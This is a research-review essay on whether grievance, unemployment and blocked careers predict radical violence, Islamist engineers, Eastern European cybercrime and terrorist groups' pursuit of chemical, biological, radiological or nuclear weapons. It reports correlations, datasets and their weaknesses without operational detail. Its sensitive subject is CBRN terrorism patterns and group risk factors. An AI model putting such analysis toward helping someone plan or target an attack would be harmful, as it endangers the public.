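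In studies of violent and nonviolent American radicals, group grievances predicted radical attitudes, and those attitudes predicted violence. If group deprivation affects behaviour only through attitudes, its correlation with behaviour should be roughly 0.05, the product of its correlation with attitudes (0.16) and the correlation between attitudes and behaviour (0.30). The true figure could be higher if resentment also affects behaviour in other ways, for example by pushing people towards violent friends.

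Grievance may also be a poor way to distinguish violent radicals from nonviolent ones, because it is common in both groups. Da Silva, Amadio and colleagues describe a comparison by Bart Schuurman and Sarah Carthy in which access to weapons and alignment with a group that mainly used violence were strongly associated with terrorism. Radicals who were raising children, or who had joined an extremist but nonviolent group, were more likely to stay nonviolent.

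Unemployment is the one economic hardship that seems to matter more for behaviour than for attitudes. *Does context matter?* reports a correlation between unemployment and radical behaviour of 0.29 in Europe and 0.14 in other democracies. Wolfowicz suggests that the correlation is higher in Europe because Muslims and immigrants are further behind everyone else in the job market there. The European figure comes from only two studies, one Dutch and one British, and the correlation for recent job loss (0.37) also comes from two samples. The job-loss correlation fits both theories, since someone who loses a job can feel cheated, worthless or both. It could also arise because people without jobs have more free time to spend with violent friends.

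The behaviour column isn't directly comparable with the other two, because *r* depends on how many violent people a study includes. In the invented country of ten million adults, where resentful people attacked at five times the rate of everyone else, the correlation between resentment and attacks was only 0.0014. If a researcher there compared equal numbers of attackers and non-attackers, the correlation would be about 0.31, even though the difference in attack rates was the same. A high figure for behaviour may therefore partly reflect how researchers chose their samples.

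### What a correlation of 0.19 means

Jahnke, Abad Borger and Beelmann (2022), in *Predictors of Political Violence Outcomes among Young People*, pooled 422 correlations from 95 samples of adolescents and young adults in 23 countries. Group relative deprivation correlated with political violence outcomes at 0.19 on average. The correlation was 0.30 for realistic threat, the sense that another group endangers the safety or resources of one's own. Perceived threat may therefore matter more than relative deprivation.

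The correlation of 0.19 between felt group deprivation and the outcomes means that they share about 3.6% of their variation. For realistic threat, the figure is 9%. If felt deprivation and support for violence both follow bell curves, about 56% of people with above-average feelings of deprivation would also be above average in their support for violence, compared with 44% of everyone else, so felt deprivation would predict a person's views only slightly better than chance.

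The difference is larger at the extremes. Someone more resentful than 84% of the population has about a 1.5% chance of being among the 1% who support violence most, compared with about 0.5% for someone less resentful than 84%. That is nearly a threefold difference, but more than 98% of people as resentful as the first person are not in that top 1%.

A small correlation between resentment and support for violence can still matter for a whole country. Suppose resentment rose across a population of ten million adults until the average adult was as resentful as someone at the old 69th percentile. If resentment causes support for violence, the number of adults who support violence as strongly as the top 1% once did would rise from 100,000 to about 128,000. If fewer than 1% of those extra 28,000 ever became violent, there would be fewer than 280 more violent people. A government might well want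 to prevent that, but it couldn't identify those people by looking for resentment.

These calculations assume that the relationship is the same among extreme people as among ordinary ones, which may not be true. *Individual Differences in Personality Moderate the Effects of Perceived Group Deprivation* reports, from a representative UK survey, that the effect of group deprivation depends on personality. An average correlation could therefore combine a strong effect on a few people with almost none on the rest.

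### Cause, effect or excuse

Most of this research can't show that resentment came before radical views. Of Wolfowicz and colleagues' 206 samples, 186 were cross-sectional, so researchers measured everything at the same time. Only 22 samples included any measure of violent behaviour, and 10 of those used self-reports.

A person's sense of grievance could instead be a result of joining a radical movement, where members hear every day about how others have wronged their group. *The unfairness we feel* suggests that angry people who feel deprived selectively notice evidence that confirms the feeling, which makes them angrier.

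Attackers' own explanations are even harder to interpret. A man who writes a manifesto before a shooting wants readers to think that someone drove him to it, whether or not that is true. Studies that classify offenders by the complaints they voiced, as Corner and Taylor's did, can't easily separate motives from justifications. By contrast, a prison sentence or a lost job leaves a dated record, which is more accurate than a survey answer about resentment. Because inaccurate measurement usually lowers a correlation, criminal history may appear to be a stronger predictor than felt injustice partly because it is measured more accurately.

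Survey wording can instead raise correlations. Wood and Hales cite a typical question about intentions, which asks whether people would join a protest against the oppression of their group even if it might turn violent. Someone who doesn't think their group is oppressed has little reason to say yes. Questions like this build the grievance into the outcome, which may be one reason group deprivation has a much higher correlation with intentions than with attitudes. Another may be that 12 of the 17 samples on deprivation and intentions concerned Islamist violence. The correlation was 0.37 in those samples, compared with 0.22 in the three that didn't focus on one ideology.

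Studies that follow people over time offer the theory some support. Jahnke and colleagues reviewed seven of these, along with one intervention study, and report that they mainly confirm the cross-sectional results. This makes it less likely that the correlations result only from measuring everything at once. But Wolfowicz and colleagues, who had nine longitudinal samples, warn that the surveys were close together and that views changed little between them. Most participants may have formed their opinions before the first survey.

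Experiments are better at showing the direction of cause and effect, because the researcher decides who has the bad experience. In two experiments that Wolfowicz and colleagues describe, people who had just been excluded or ostracized became more willing to join a radical group and to act violently for it. This is good evidence that rejection can change what people say they would do. It supports Kruglanski's account at least as much as relative deprivation, because being left out is a loss of standing and need not involve comparing groups. The experiments also used a brief snub in a laboratory, which is very different from years of discrimination.

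Experimenters cannot ethically wait to see whether participants attack someone, and following people until they do is impractical. In the invented country, which has 28 attacks a year, a researcher who questioned 10,000 people at random would expect to wait about 36 years for one attack among them.

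## Engineers in militant movements, programmers in cybercrime

Poverty and resentment predict little in the population as a whole, but they could matter more among people with technical training. Someone who trains for a demanding profession and then can't get a decent job in it has both a reason to be angry and skills that could do damage. Researchers have looked for such people among Islamist militants, many of whom studied engineering, and among Eastern European programmers, some of whom write malware.

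### Who the engineers were

In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog ask why so many Islamist militants were engineers. They listed 497 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. The list covers 35 nationalities, 36 groups and three decades, according to Reading Religion's review of the book. Cherif (2016) mentions a second list, of 344 militants born or raised in Western countries.

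Gambetta and Hertog searched public sources for each person's education and often found nothing. In an earlier version of the first list, with 404 names, they found the level of schooling of 284 people. Of these, 196 had been to university, and the researchers could identify what 178 of them had studied. Of those 178, 78 (44%) had studied engineering, compared with about 18% of male students in the same countries. The odds that a university-educated militant had studied engineering were therefore about three and a half times as high as for male students in general.

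Missing information can't explain the high share of engineers. Even if none of the other 326 militants was an engineer, engineers would make up 19% of the list, compared with about 3.5% of working men in those countries. Still, only a tiny share of engineers ever joined a violent group.

### Frustrated ambition and a cast of mind

Gambetta and Hertog think two things caused the pattern, one of which is frustrated ambition. Engineering and medicine are the hardest courses to get into in Muslim countries, so they attract the most ambitious students. Many governments there expanded their universities and told engineers they would modernise the country, but the economy failed to provide the jobs. Gambetta and Hertog told Good Authority, a political science website, that engineers and, to a lesser extent, doctors are overrepresented in radical groups when the economy goes bad.

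The other explanation is mindset. In surveys from several countries, engineering graduates were on average more easily disgusted than other graduates, more attached to their own group, and more in need of clear-cut answers. Gambetta and Hertog argue that Islamist and far-right ideologies suit people with these traits because they promise a pure and orderly society, while far-left ideologies don't.

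They compared different kinds of militants to separate the two causes. The table shows how they judge each case, with figures from the earlier version of their research. The last column covers only militants with a known university education.

| Militants | Blocked careers | Ideology suits the cast of mind | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamists, Muslim countries except Saudi Arabia | Yes | Yes | 77 of 169 |
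| Islamists, Saudi Arabia | No | Yes | 2 of 20 |
| Islamists, Western countries | No | Yes | 13 of 22 |
| Far right, Germany and Austria | No | Yes | 6 of 29 |
| Far left, Europe and Latin America | No | No | Almost none |
| Far left, Iran and Turkey in the 1970s | Yes | No | Many |

The best evidence for frustrated ambition as an explanation comes from Saudi Arabia, which had good jobs for nearly all its engineers and where few of them became militants. Two of the 20 Saudi militants were engineers. If engineers had been as common among them as among militants from the other Muslim countries, we would expect about nine, and the chance of finding two or fewer would be less than one in a thousand. The largest group of graduates among the Saudi militants had studied Islam, a subject with very poor job prospects in the kingdom. But this is only one country, and people who choose to study religion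 may be more open to a religious cause whatever their prospects.

Saudi Arabia is also a problem for the theory. The table has the same entries for Saudi Arabia and Western countries, yet engineers are rare among Saudi militants and a majority among Western ones. If mindset was enough to make engineers so common among Western militants, it should have made them common among Saudi militants too. Engineers from immigrant families in the West may also have had blocked careers, but then the Western militants don't show the effect of mindset alone.

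The comparison with doctors and scientists is better evidence that temperament matters. They faced the same bad job market as engineers and were often as common in peaceful Islamist movements, but the violent groups had only 23 of them, compared with 78 engineers. Something other than blocked careers seems to have drawn engineers in particular to violence.

Surveys of political views give the idea mixed support. In a 1984 survey of American academics, 46% of the engineers were both religious and conservative, the highest share in any field. But in a 1998 survey of 16 mostly Western countries, people in engineering jobs were no more religious than other graduates. About 14% of the engineers were both religious and right-wing, compared with the 9% expected if the two traits were unrelated.

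No one asked the militants how they felt about their careers. Gambetta and Hertog inferred their frustration mostly from the job market, a kind of inference that Smith and colleagues ruled out. Case studies of Egypt, Jordan and Syria make it more plausible, but they don't show that the engineers who became militants were more frustrated than those who didn't. Reading Religion notes that Gambetta and Hertog say relative deprivation can't predict whether people turn to violent or peaceful politics.

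### Whether groups wanted engineers for their skills

Gambetta and Hertog reject the simpler explanation that militant groups recruit engineers to build bombs, because engineers were no more likely than other graduates to have technical roles. Among the engineers whose role they could identify, only 15% made bombs. In Hamas, many engineers were senior managers. They also doubt that an engineering degree helps much in making bombs, since a former soldier or a car mechanic would probably be as good at it, and plenty of other groups built effective bombs without engineers.

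Some evidence supports the other side. Three of the four September 11 pilots were engineers, and a 2005 British intelligence dossier described recruiters on university campuses looking for people with technical qualifications, especially in engineering and computing. Gambetta and Hertog suspect that such recruiters wanted a clever but obedient temperament more than technical skill.

Groups could also have wanted engineers for their general ability, whatever they had studied. Selective groups recruit this way in Bueno de Mesquita's model, where recessions raise the quality of recruits. This explanation is consistent with the low share of bomb-makers, and it would explain why militants were so well educated. But it doesn't explain why there were so few doctors, because medicine is about as hard to get into as engineering.

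If Gambetta and Hertog are right, most of these engineers never used their training for the cause, unlike the scientists of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that made nerve gas. So even if blocked careers helped turn engineers into militants, this isn't evidence that blocked careers lead people to misuse what they know.

### Programmers without good jobs

Cybercriminals do misuse their technical knowledge, and there are far more of them than engineers in militant movements. Lusthaus (2025), in *The Cybercrime Industry*, argues that unemployment and underemployment drive much of cybercrime, most clearly in the former Soviet Union. The Soviet system left behind excellent technical schools, but a few large companies with ties to the state dominate the technology sector, and young people with ideas can't easily raise money. Some of them start criminal businesses instead, and programmers who can't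 get good legal jobs work for them. A former American law enforcement agent told Lusthaus that many Eastern European cybercriminals would take a legitimate opportunity "in a heartbeat".

The history of the region fits this. *Lawless Cyberspace* (Rodeheffer, 2025) describes how the economic collapse of the 1990s left many technical specialists without proper work just as the internet arrived. Pavlovich, a former hacker who went to prison, told Fortune (2017), "No one wanted to work at a factory and make $200 a month."

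These accounts are harder to weigh. Lusthaus interviewed almost 250 people in 20 countries over seven years, but only 20 were former cybercriminals. Most interviewees worked for the police or security companies and were giving their opinion of other people's motives. The criminals' own explanations may be excuses. Pavlovich also said that he and his friends "were almost Robin Hoods".

Thousands of people in Russian-speaking countries hack to supplement another income, and a smaller number live on hacking entirely. But Rodeheffer reports that computing jobs in Belarus and Ukraine often pay several times the average salary in other sectors. A programmer in Minsk may therefore be well paid by local standards but badly paid compared with one in Berlin. If he resents the difference, he feels relative deprivation, but he may just want more money without resenting anything.

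Weak law enforcement could matter as much as pay, because a programmer who faces little risk of arrest can be tempted into crime without being desperate. In the 1990s the former Soviet states lacked the laws and resources to police computer crime, and some had no suitable laws until the 2000s. Software piracy flourished in Russia when there was no penalty for it. Later, shell companies made it easy to turn stolen card numbers into cash.

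Much of the work in cybercrime also takes little skill. In *Cybercriminals are not as anonymous as we think* (University of Oxford), Lusthaus and the criminologist Federico Varese discuss internet fraud in Romania, where the average salary was €398 a month. "Almost anyone can do it," Varese said. They describe good technical education and low pay, but also corruption and personal connections. In one small community, a scam spread from neighbour to neighbour "like a disease". In the town of Râmnicu Vâlcea, people saw friends driving expensive cars and facing few consequences, and wanted to join in.

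KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported on a study that found that cybercrime, like legal industries, has developed its own tedious support jobs. Richard Clayton, one of the researchers, said that cybercrime is neither lucrative nor exciting for most of the people involved. If so, a legal job might not need to pay very much to compete.

### The World Cybercrime Index

If the underemployment account is right, the most technical cybercrime should come from countries with many trained programmers and too few good jobs. Testing this requires knowing where cybercriminals live, which they hide. *Exploring the global geography of cybercrime and its driving forces* maps internet addresses linked to cybercrime and finds most of them in high-income regions. This doesn't necessarily count against the account, because the addresses show only where the machines are, and a Romanian can run an attack from hijacked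 computers in the United States.

*Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index* (Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues, 2024) instead draws on a 2021 survey of 92 investigators and intelligence officers. For each of five types of profit-driven cybercrime, these experts named up to five countries as the main sources and rated the offenders there from 1 to 10 for impact, professionalism and technical skill. A country's score for each type is its average rating, times the share of experts who named it, times ten. If half the experts named a country and gave it an average of 8, it would score 40 out of 100.

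| Rank | Country | Overall | Technical products | Scams | Cashing out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Russia | 58.4 | 82.2 | 21.7 | 41.6 |
| 2 | Ukraine | 36.4 | 53.0 | 11.2 | 31.3 |
| 4 | United States | 25.0 | 27.6 | 22.7 | 26.6 |
| 5 | Nigeria | 21.3 | 7.9 | 52.2 | 14.9 |
| 6 | Romania | 14.8 | 17.8 | 13.2 | 11.5 |
| 7 | North Korea | 10.6 | 8.7 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 8 | United Kingdom | 9.0 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 21.6 |
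| 10 | India | 6.1 | 4.5 | 12.8 | 3.0 |
| 12 | Belarus | 3.9 | 11.9 | – | – |
| 15 | Moldova | 2.6 | 6.7 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

Russia and Ukraine fit the account well. They rank first and second, and their highest scores are for technical products such as malware. Belarus and Moldova have the same technical profile on a much smaller scale. Romania fits less well because it scores high on both technical work and scams.

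Nigeria does not fit this pattern. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre, blames poverty and unemployment for cybercrime there. Hardship may well be the cause, but Nigeria specialises in scams, which need persuasion more than programming, so the hardship is not that of trained programmers. India is a more awkward case. The Belfer Center attributes organised cybercrime there to the gap between skilled people and technical jobs, which is almost exactly Lusthaus's argument. But India's highest score is also for scams, and its score for technical products is lower than Moldova's.

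The United States has an enormous legitimate technology industry, yet it scores higher than Romania for technical products. The index doesn't adjust for population, though, and the United States has about 17 times as many people, so an American programmer may still be much less likely than a Romanian one to turn to crime. The United Kingdom's eighth place is less of a problem, because its high score is for laundering money, not writing malware.

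Countries with frustrated graduates but little cybercrime would also be evidence against this explanation. Egypt, Jordan and Syria, where Gambetta and Hertog think blocked careers radicalised engineers, are not in the survey's top 15 for cybercrime. This is only a rough check, because their engineers' career problems began decades before the survey and most engineers are not programmers.

The rankings also depend on whom the researchers asked. Thirty-nine experts were from Europe and 27 from North America, but only eight were from Africa and three from South America. Many of the experts may have heard the story about jobless Russian programmers, though that would affect their ratings only if it influenced which countries they named. Bruce and colleagues leave causes to future research. A proper test would compare countries' scores with the number of technical graduates and the jobs open to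 them, and account for corruption and policing.

### Teenagers, state employees and AI

Some hackers are too young to have had a career blocked. *The Kids Aren't Alright* (Uren, 2025) describes an online funnel that turns children into cybercriminals. New America gives the example of an 18-year-old whom Indian police arrested in May 2025 over attacks on more than 50 government bodies. Teenagers might be motivated by the expectation of poor prospects, but curiosity and the wish to impress friends are at least as plausible.

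Motives can also change as hackers get older. The first hackers, in the late 1950s, were students experimenting with university computers. Many early members of the software piracy scene believed that software should be free. In 2005, a Russian interior ministry official told a conference that hackers who had played pranks as adolescents had moved on to serious financial crime. Rodeheffer calls credit card fraud a "gateway drug" because it taught hackers about payment systems, encryption and anonymity. The fraud also paid for nightclubs and expensive cars, so status and money were hard to separate as motives.

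British and Dutch police run programmes that try to steer young offenders towards legal work. Lusthaus wants similar schemes in Eastern Europe, along with investment and jobs. Providing these would be the most direct test of his argument, but he told the University of Oxford that there was no rigorous research on whether this approach works and that he only suspects it would.

Criminals who use AI are not necessarily unemployed. North Korea places its citizens in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, some with salaries in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Evan Gordenker of the security firm Palo Alto Networks told a United Nations committee that his team had seen AI turn a North Korean accent into an American one during live job interviews (Fortune, 2026). The regime has separate specialists to write the résumés, sit the interviews and do the work. Because these people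 are following the state's orders, the scheme can't show whether unemployment leads people to misuse AI, only that AI can remove an obstacle for people who already had a reason to cheat.

### Crime that pays and attacks that don't

Higher legal pay can make cybercrime less attractive to programmers. Suppose a programmer can earn $1,000 a month legally or $1,800 writing malware, and wants at least $500 extra to make up for the risk of prison. He takes the malware job because it pays $800 more. If legal pay rises to $1,400, the difference falls to $400 and he turns the malware job down.

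Releasing a virus to kill thousands of people earns the attacker nothing, so evidence that wages affect cybercrime tells us little about how they would affect attacks like this. A good job might still give a potential attacker more to lose or leave him less resentful. The case of the Saudi engineers is some evidence for this, but it concerns joining a movement, not mass killing.

Pay could still matter indirectly, because people who want money sell their skills to people with other aims. According to Rodeheffer, some sellers offer unknown software flaws to both criminals and governments, and other hackers break into networks only to sell the access. An attacker who wanted to cause destruction could hire a programmer who would never have planned an attack himself. The programmer might have turned down the work if he had a better job.

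## Which armed groups sought chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons

Few violent groups ever try to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The Global Terrorism Database lists 181,691 terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2017, of which only 433 (0.24%) involved CBRN weapons, according to *Breaking taboos* (Asal, Avdan and Ackerman, 2023). The groups that have sought such weapons vary widely and include al-Qaeda, Hamas, Basque separatists, Colombian guerrillas and the Scottish National Liberation Army.

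Several research teams have compared these groups with the far larger number that kept to guns and explosives. Most find that groups with many allies are more likely to seek CBRN weapons, but they disagree about the role of religion. They have much less to say about hardship, because they measured countries' wealth rather than how deprived or aggrieved a group's members were.

### What the databases count

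The main source is a database of CBRN events that START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, compiles from public sources. *Pick Your POICN*, the article that introduced it, covered 517 events from 1990 to 2017. Binder (2025) reports in *Foundational Datasets* that the total had reached 593 by January 2025, partly because START's researchers had found older cases.

Events include more than attacks. Ackerman and colleagues, who used an earlier version, counted everything from actual use down to a "protoplot", such as a group hiring a weapons scientist or police finding a chemical weapons manual. This is broader than pursuit defined as taking concrete steps, since someone who owns a manual may never use it.

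| Ideology | Events, 1990–2024 | Attacks and attempted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Islamist | 199 | 70 |
| Ethnonationalist | 126 | 56 |
| Cult | 44 | 27 |
| Left-wing | 41 | 28 |
| Right-wing | 22 | 2 |
| Anti-abortion | 22 | 22 |
| Animal rights | 11 | 8 |
| All others | 68 | 26 |
| Unknown | 60 | 45 |
| Total | 593 | 284 |

The 284 attacks killed at least 546 people over 35 years. Most of the attacks were chemical. Only 28 used a biological agent, and since 2011 every biological attack has used a toxin, a poison such as ricin that comes from a living thing but can't spread from person to person. Studies of "CBRN pursuit" are therefore mostly about who tried to use poisonous chemicals, and may not apply to someone who wants to start an epidemic.

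A few campaigns also account for much of the total. Binder traces the main surges to Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. At least 43% of the attacks took place during an insurgency. The number of events has mostly fallen since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten.

Some of these events may never have happened. Breiger (2016) attributes the uncertainty to conflicting reports, the sympathies of those reporting, and a tendency to count incidents as CBRN terrorism that turn out not to be. Ackerman and Pinson (2016), in *Speaking Truth to Sources*, describe many of the reported incidents as controversial and devise a way to score how much confidence each source deserves. The totals also depend on how strictly cases are screened. *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks* leaves out ambiguous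 cases and finds 390 attacks in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2018, while Asal, Avdan and Ackerman found 433 over a period one year shorter.

Other events are missing from the data. Binder knows of 32 CBRN plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, and in 12 of those cases they then planned a conventional attack. He suspects that more bombers and gunmen first considered CBRN weapons without anyone finding out. If so, some groups that researchers class as uninterested in these weapons did consider them.

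START's main database also leaves out purely criminal cases, which is an important gap for studying grievance. A worker who poisons his employer's customers because he feels cheated has a clear grievance, but the database excludes him because he has no ideology. START has begun a separate database of such crimes, with 71 events so far. In many of them, the offender attacked the public to hurt an employer or a business rival.

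To learn what distinguishes groups that sought these weapons, researchers also need records of groups that never showed interest. Most of the studies take these from Big Allied and Dangerous, a dataset that records each group's size, ideology, funding, territory, allies and rivals year by year. Ackerman and colleagues used a version with 580 organisations active between 1998 and 2007. *CBRN Activity and Attacks by Insurgent Organizations* (Asal, Rethemeyer and colleagues, 2015) describes a narrower version for 1998 to 2012, limited to insurgents whose fighting with a government caused at least 25 battle deaths in at least one year. Both versions start too late to cover the best-known case, Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway.

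A third collection, the CBRN Terrorism Dataset, runs from 1990 to 2016 and includes individuals as well as groups. McCann (2021) used it in *Islamic extremism and CBRN terrorism*.

### Allies, rivals and earlier killings

START's *Terrorist Groups and Weapons of Mass Destruction* describes an early comparison of 395 terrorist groups active between 1998 and 2005, of which 22 had pursued or used CBRN weapons. The researchers used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of an outcome with the others held constant. Groups were more likely to have pursued or used CBRN weapons if they had well-developed alliances, many members, or a base in a country with strong economic ties to the rest of the world. Religious ideology and state sponsorship made no significant difference.

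Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer (2012), in *Connections Can Be Toxic*, also found that alliances and global connections mattered to whether a group sought CBRN weapons, and that religious ideology didn't. They also found that groups based in authoritarian countries were more likely to seek them.

Allies might matter because they can pass on materials, know-how and the argument that such weapons are justified. The result for authoritarian countries is harder to interpret. Repression may make people angry enough to want such weapons, which would support a grievance explanation. But it may also hamper intelligence gathering, as Campbell and Murdie have argued, so that more plots get started.

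The study by Ackerman and colleagues is larger. It counts each year of each group's existence as a separate case, for a total of 2,828 group-years. The table shows how much the probability of seeking or using chemical weapons differs, in percentage points, between the lowest and highest value of each factor. An asterisk marks results that pass only a lenient test of statistical significance, and a dash means no significant effect.

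| Factor | Seeking chemical weapons | Using or trying to use them |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths the group caused that year | 99 | 1.9 |
| Number of alliances | 26 | 4.4 |
| Number of rivalries | 2.7* | 3.4 |
| Islamist ideology | 3.0 | – |
| Left-wing ideology | 2.3 | 0.5* |
| Wealth of home country | 3.3* | – |
| Democracy in home country | – | – |
| Size of group | – | – |

The figure of 99 comes from an extreme comparison between a group that killed nobody and one that killed 2,996 people in a year, the toll of September 11. The average was about eight deaths, which raised the probability by less than one point. Even 100 deaths raised it by only about one point. Alliances also have a modest effect in the normal range, since a group with 15 of them was only about 3 points more likely to seek chemical weapons.

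Rivals seem to affect whether groups use chemical weapons more than whether they seek them. Each extra rival raised the probability of use by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Ackerman and colleagues link this to "outbidding", in which groups that compete for the same supporters try to outdo each other in violence. In the 59 group-years in which a group showed any interest in chemical weapons, groups with a state sponsor were about 45 percentage points less likely to go on to use them, probably because sponsors feared that other states would retaliate against them. Both results concern the calculations of leaders, who may want or decide against a chemical weapon for reasons unrelated to how wronged their followers feel.

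Publicity could create some of these correlations. If the coders found no clear evidence of an alliance, they recorded none, and if they didn't know a group's size, they assumed it had fewer than 100 members. Journalists and intelligence agencies write far more about al-Qaeda than about obscure militias, so they are more likely to discover al-Qaeda's allies and chemical plots, and may miss those of the militias.

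### How well the models pick out seekers

Ackerman and colleagues also checked how often their models were right. They flagged a group-year if its predicted probability was at least ten times an average group's. For biological weapons, they also tried a stricter cutoff of 100 times.

| Outcome | Actual cases | Cases the model caught | Group-years flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
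| Using chemical weapons | 12 | 7 | 179 | 4% |
| Seeking chemical weapons | 46 | 16 | 64 | 25% |
| Seeking biological weapons | 9 | 8 | 823 | 1% |
| Seeking biological weapons, stricter cutoff | 9 | 7 | 104 | 7% |

The model for seeking chemical weapons missed two-thirds of the cases, but a quarter of its flags were right, compared with a base rate of 1.6%. This is useful because there are so few armed groups that the model flagged only about seven a year, which a security service could easily watch. In the invented country of ten million adults, by contrast, the service would have to watch a million resentful people to find the ten who attacked. Ackerman and colleagues recommend using the models to narrow down a list of groups, not to predict which ones will act.

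The real performance is probably worse, because the models were tested on the same data used to build them. All 16 correct flags for seeking chemical weapons went to six groups, and 13 of them went to al-Qaeda, its Iraqi branch and Hamas, which any security service would have been watching anyway. The model missed the Scottish National Liberation Army in all three years that the group showed an interest.

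### Insurgents who break taboos

*Breaking taboos* examines 140 insurgent groups from 1998 to 2012. Its main result is that groups that attacked cultural sites were more likely to pursue or use CBRN weapons. Asal, Avdan and Ackerman give the example of the Taliban, who blew up the giant Buddha statues at Bamiyan in 2001. They think both kinds of act come from a wish to shock people by doing what even most violent groups won't do.

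The estimated chance of CBRN activity in the following year was less than 1% for a group that had no allies and had not attacked a cultural site. An attack on a cultural site raised it to almost 6%, or to nearly 50% if the group also had more than ten allies. However, only eight groups ever attacked such a site, in 11 group-years altogether, so the result could depend on two or three of them.

Here too, the likelihood of seeking CBRN weapons differed by about 25 points between groups with the fewest alliances and those with the most. Neither religious ideology nor the number of people a group killed made a significant difference, although the number killed had been one of the best predictors in the 2014 study. Groups in the richest countries were about 26 points more likely to seek CBRN weapons than groups in the poorest.

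### Why the studies disagree about religion

Ivanova and Sandler (2007), in *CBRN Attack Perpetrators*, found that groups without a fundamentalist ideology were just as likely to stage CBRN attacks as fundamentalist ones. In McCann's models, by contrast, Islamist ideology was one of the strongest predictors of pursuing CBRN weapons, along with being an individual rather than a group and living in a country with little ethnic diversity. Further analysis of the same dataset also linked religion to the pursuit of these weapons, whether or not it counted the chemical cases, and found that national wealth made almost no difference.

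The findings differ partly because the researchers studied different people. A sample of insurgents excludes lone attackers and most cults, because they never fight an army. It also means religious insurgents can be compared only with other groups violent enough to be in a war. McCann's dataset includes individuals and goes back to 1990, so it covers the years when Aum Shinrikyo was active.

The definition of "religious" also differs. A researcher could class anti-abortion attacks as religious, because many opponents of abortion have religious reasons, or as single-issue, because the attackers wanted one specific change. In START's database, Islamists, Sikhs and cults carried out 97 (41%) of the 239 attacks with a known ideology. Adding the 22 anti-abortion events, all of which were attacks, raises the religious share to 50%. McCann treats anti-abortion terrorism as religious and argues that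 many earlier findings lose support as a result.

The results also depend on whether a study counts attacks, groups or group-years. Suppose a cult carries out 20 chemical attacks in two years and a separatist group carries out one. Religious groups then account for 95% of the attacks, half of the groups, and two of the three group-years with an attack. But a study of group-years also treats every year in which either group carried out no chemical attack as evidence that such groups don't use chemical weapons.

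The link with religion may also depend on the stage of the plot. Ackerman and colleagues found that religious groups were slightly more likely to seek chemical weapons, but religion in general didn't predict which groups used them. A study that combines seeking and using could find a link with religion or find none, depending on how many of its cases are only plots.

Adjusting for alliances may hide an effect of religion, just as adjusting for civil liberties may hide an effect of poverty on terrorism. If jihadist groups sought chemical weapons because their allies in al-Qaeda encouraged them to, their ideology still mattered, because it determined who their allies were.

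These differences make the disagreement smaller than it seems. Islamists account for about a third of all CBRN events, more than followers of any other ideology, so a government studying where past plots came from should consider religion. But Ackerman and colleagues' estimate of 3 points means that nearly all Islamist groups, in nearly all years, showed no sign of seeking chemical weapons.

### Too few cases

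All of these studies include very few groups that sought CBRN weapons, and the precision of a regression depends mainly on the number of such groups. Adding another thousand groups that never sought these weapons would hardly improve it.

Only 22 of the 395 groups in START's comparison sought CBRN weapons. Suppose 100 of the groups were religious, and these were twice as likely as the others to seek such weapons. We would then expect about nine religious groups and 13 others among the 22. A standard significance test would miss a difference of that size about three times in five. So a study like this could find no significant effect of religion, or of any measure of hardship, even if that factor doubled the risk.

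The problem gets worse when researchers test many factors at once. Statisticians often recommend at least ten positive cases for each factor in a logistic regression. START's researchers tested ten kinds of factor, with about two cases for each kind. Ackerman and colleagues' model of biological weapons had 14 factors and nine cases. With more factors than cases, a model can fit past cases almost perfectly by chance.

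Ackerman and colleagues found that their model of which groups sought biological weapons was fragile when they ran it with both ordinary logistic regression and a version designed for rare events. A group that had sought biological weapons in one year was slightly less likely to do so the next year in the ordinary version, but more likely in the rare-events version. Ideology and earlier killings were significant only in the ordinary version. They concluded that the number of alliances was the only factor they could be fairly confident about. They couldn't analyse the actual use of biological weapons because there was only one case in ten years.

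Even the larger counts overstate the amount of evidence, because some groups are counted in more than one year. The 59 group-years of interest in chemical weapons come from only 36 groups, and al-Qaeda, its Iraqi branch, Hamas and the Colombian guerrilla group FARC account for 20 of those group-years. Al-Qaeda's interest in 2000 isn't independent of its interest in 1999. Ackerman and colleagues corrected their margins of error for this, but the correction doesn't make up for the small number of groups.

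### What the studies can say about hardship

None of these studies found that groups in poor countries were more likely to seek CBRN weapons. McCann's dataset shows almost no relationship between a country's wealth and whether groups there sought them. In the 2014 study and *Breaking taboos*, groups in rich countries were more likely to seek them. If national poverty made groups much more likely to seek these weapons, we might have expected at least one study to find that effect.

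But a country's wealth affects what groups can do as well as what they want. Ackerman and colleagues think rich countries are easier places to seek chemical weapons because they have more suppliers of the ingredients, which also makes purchases harder to detect. If poverty doubled the share of groups that wanted chemical weapons but halved the share of those groups that could take the first steps, the two effects would cancel out and a regression would show no effect of wealth.

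A country's average income is also a poor guide to how well off a group's members are. The researchers used the income of the country where a group had its main base, which may not be where its members grew up. A group of prosperous Saudis based in Afghanistan would count as poor. Even an accurate income figure wouldn't show whether members felt cheated, and Smith and colleagues raise a similar objection to inferring resentment from national statistics.

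Ethnic diversity is no better as a measure of injustice. Researchers usually measure it as the chance that two people picked at random belong to different ethnic groups. A country with two equally large groups, one of which rules and oppresses the other, scores 0.5, while a country where ten equally large groups share power peacefully scores 0.9. Ethnic grievances could be worse in the first country, so we can infer little about them from McCann's finding that pursuit is more common in less diverse countries.

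Repression is a closer measure of grievance, because people whose government tortures or imprisons them have an obvious reason to feel wronged. *Breaking taboos* included a scale of political terror and a measure of repressive campaigns against insurgents, and neither predicted CBRN activity. This is the best evidence here against a grievance explanation, but it is still weak, because all insurgents in a country get the same score on the terror scale in a given year, however differently the government treats the people they claim to represent.

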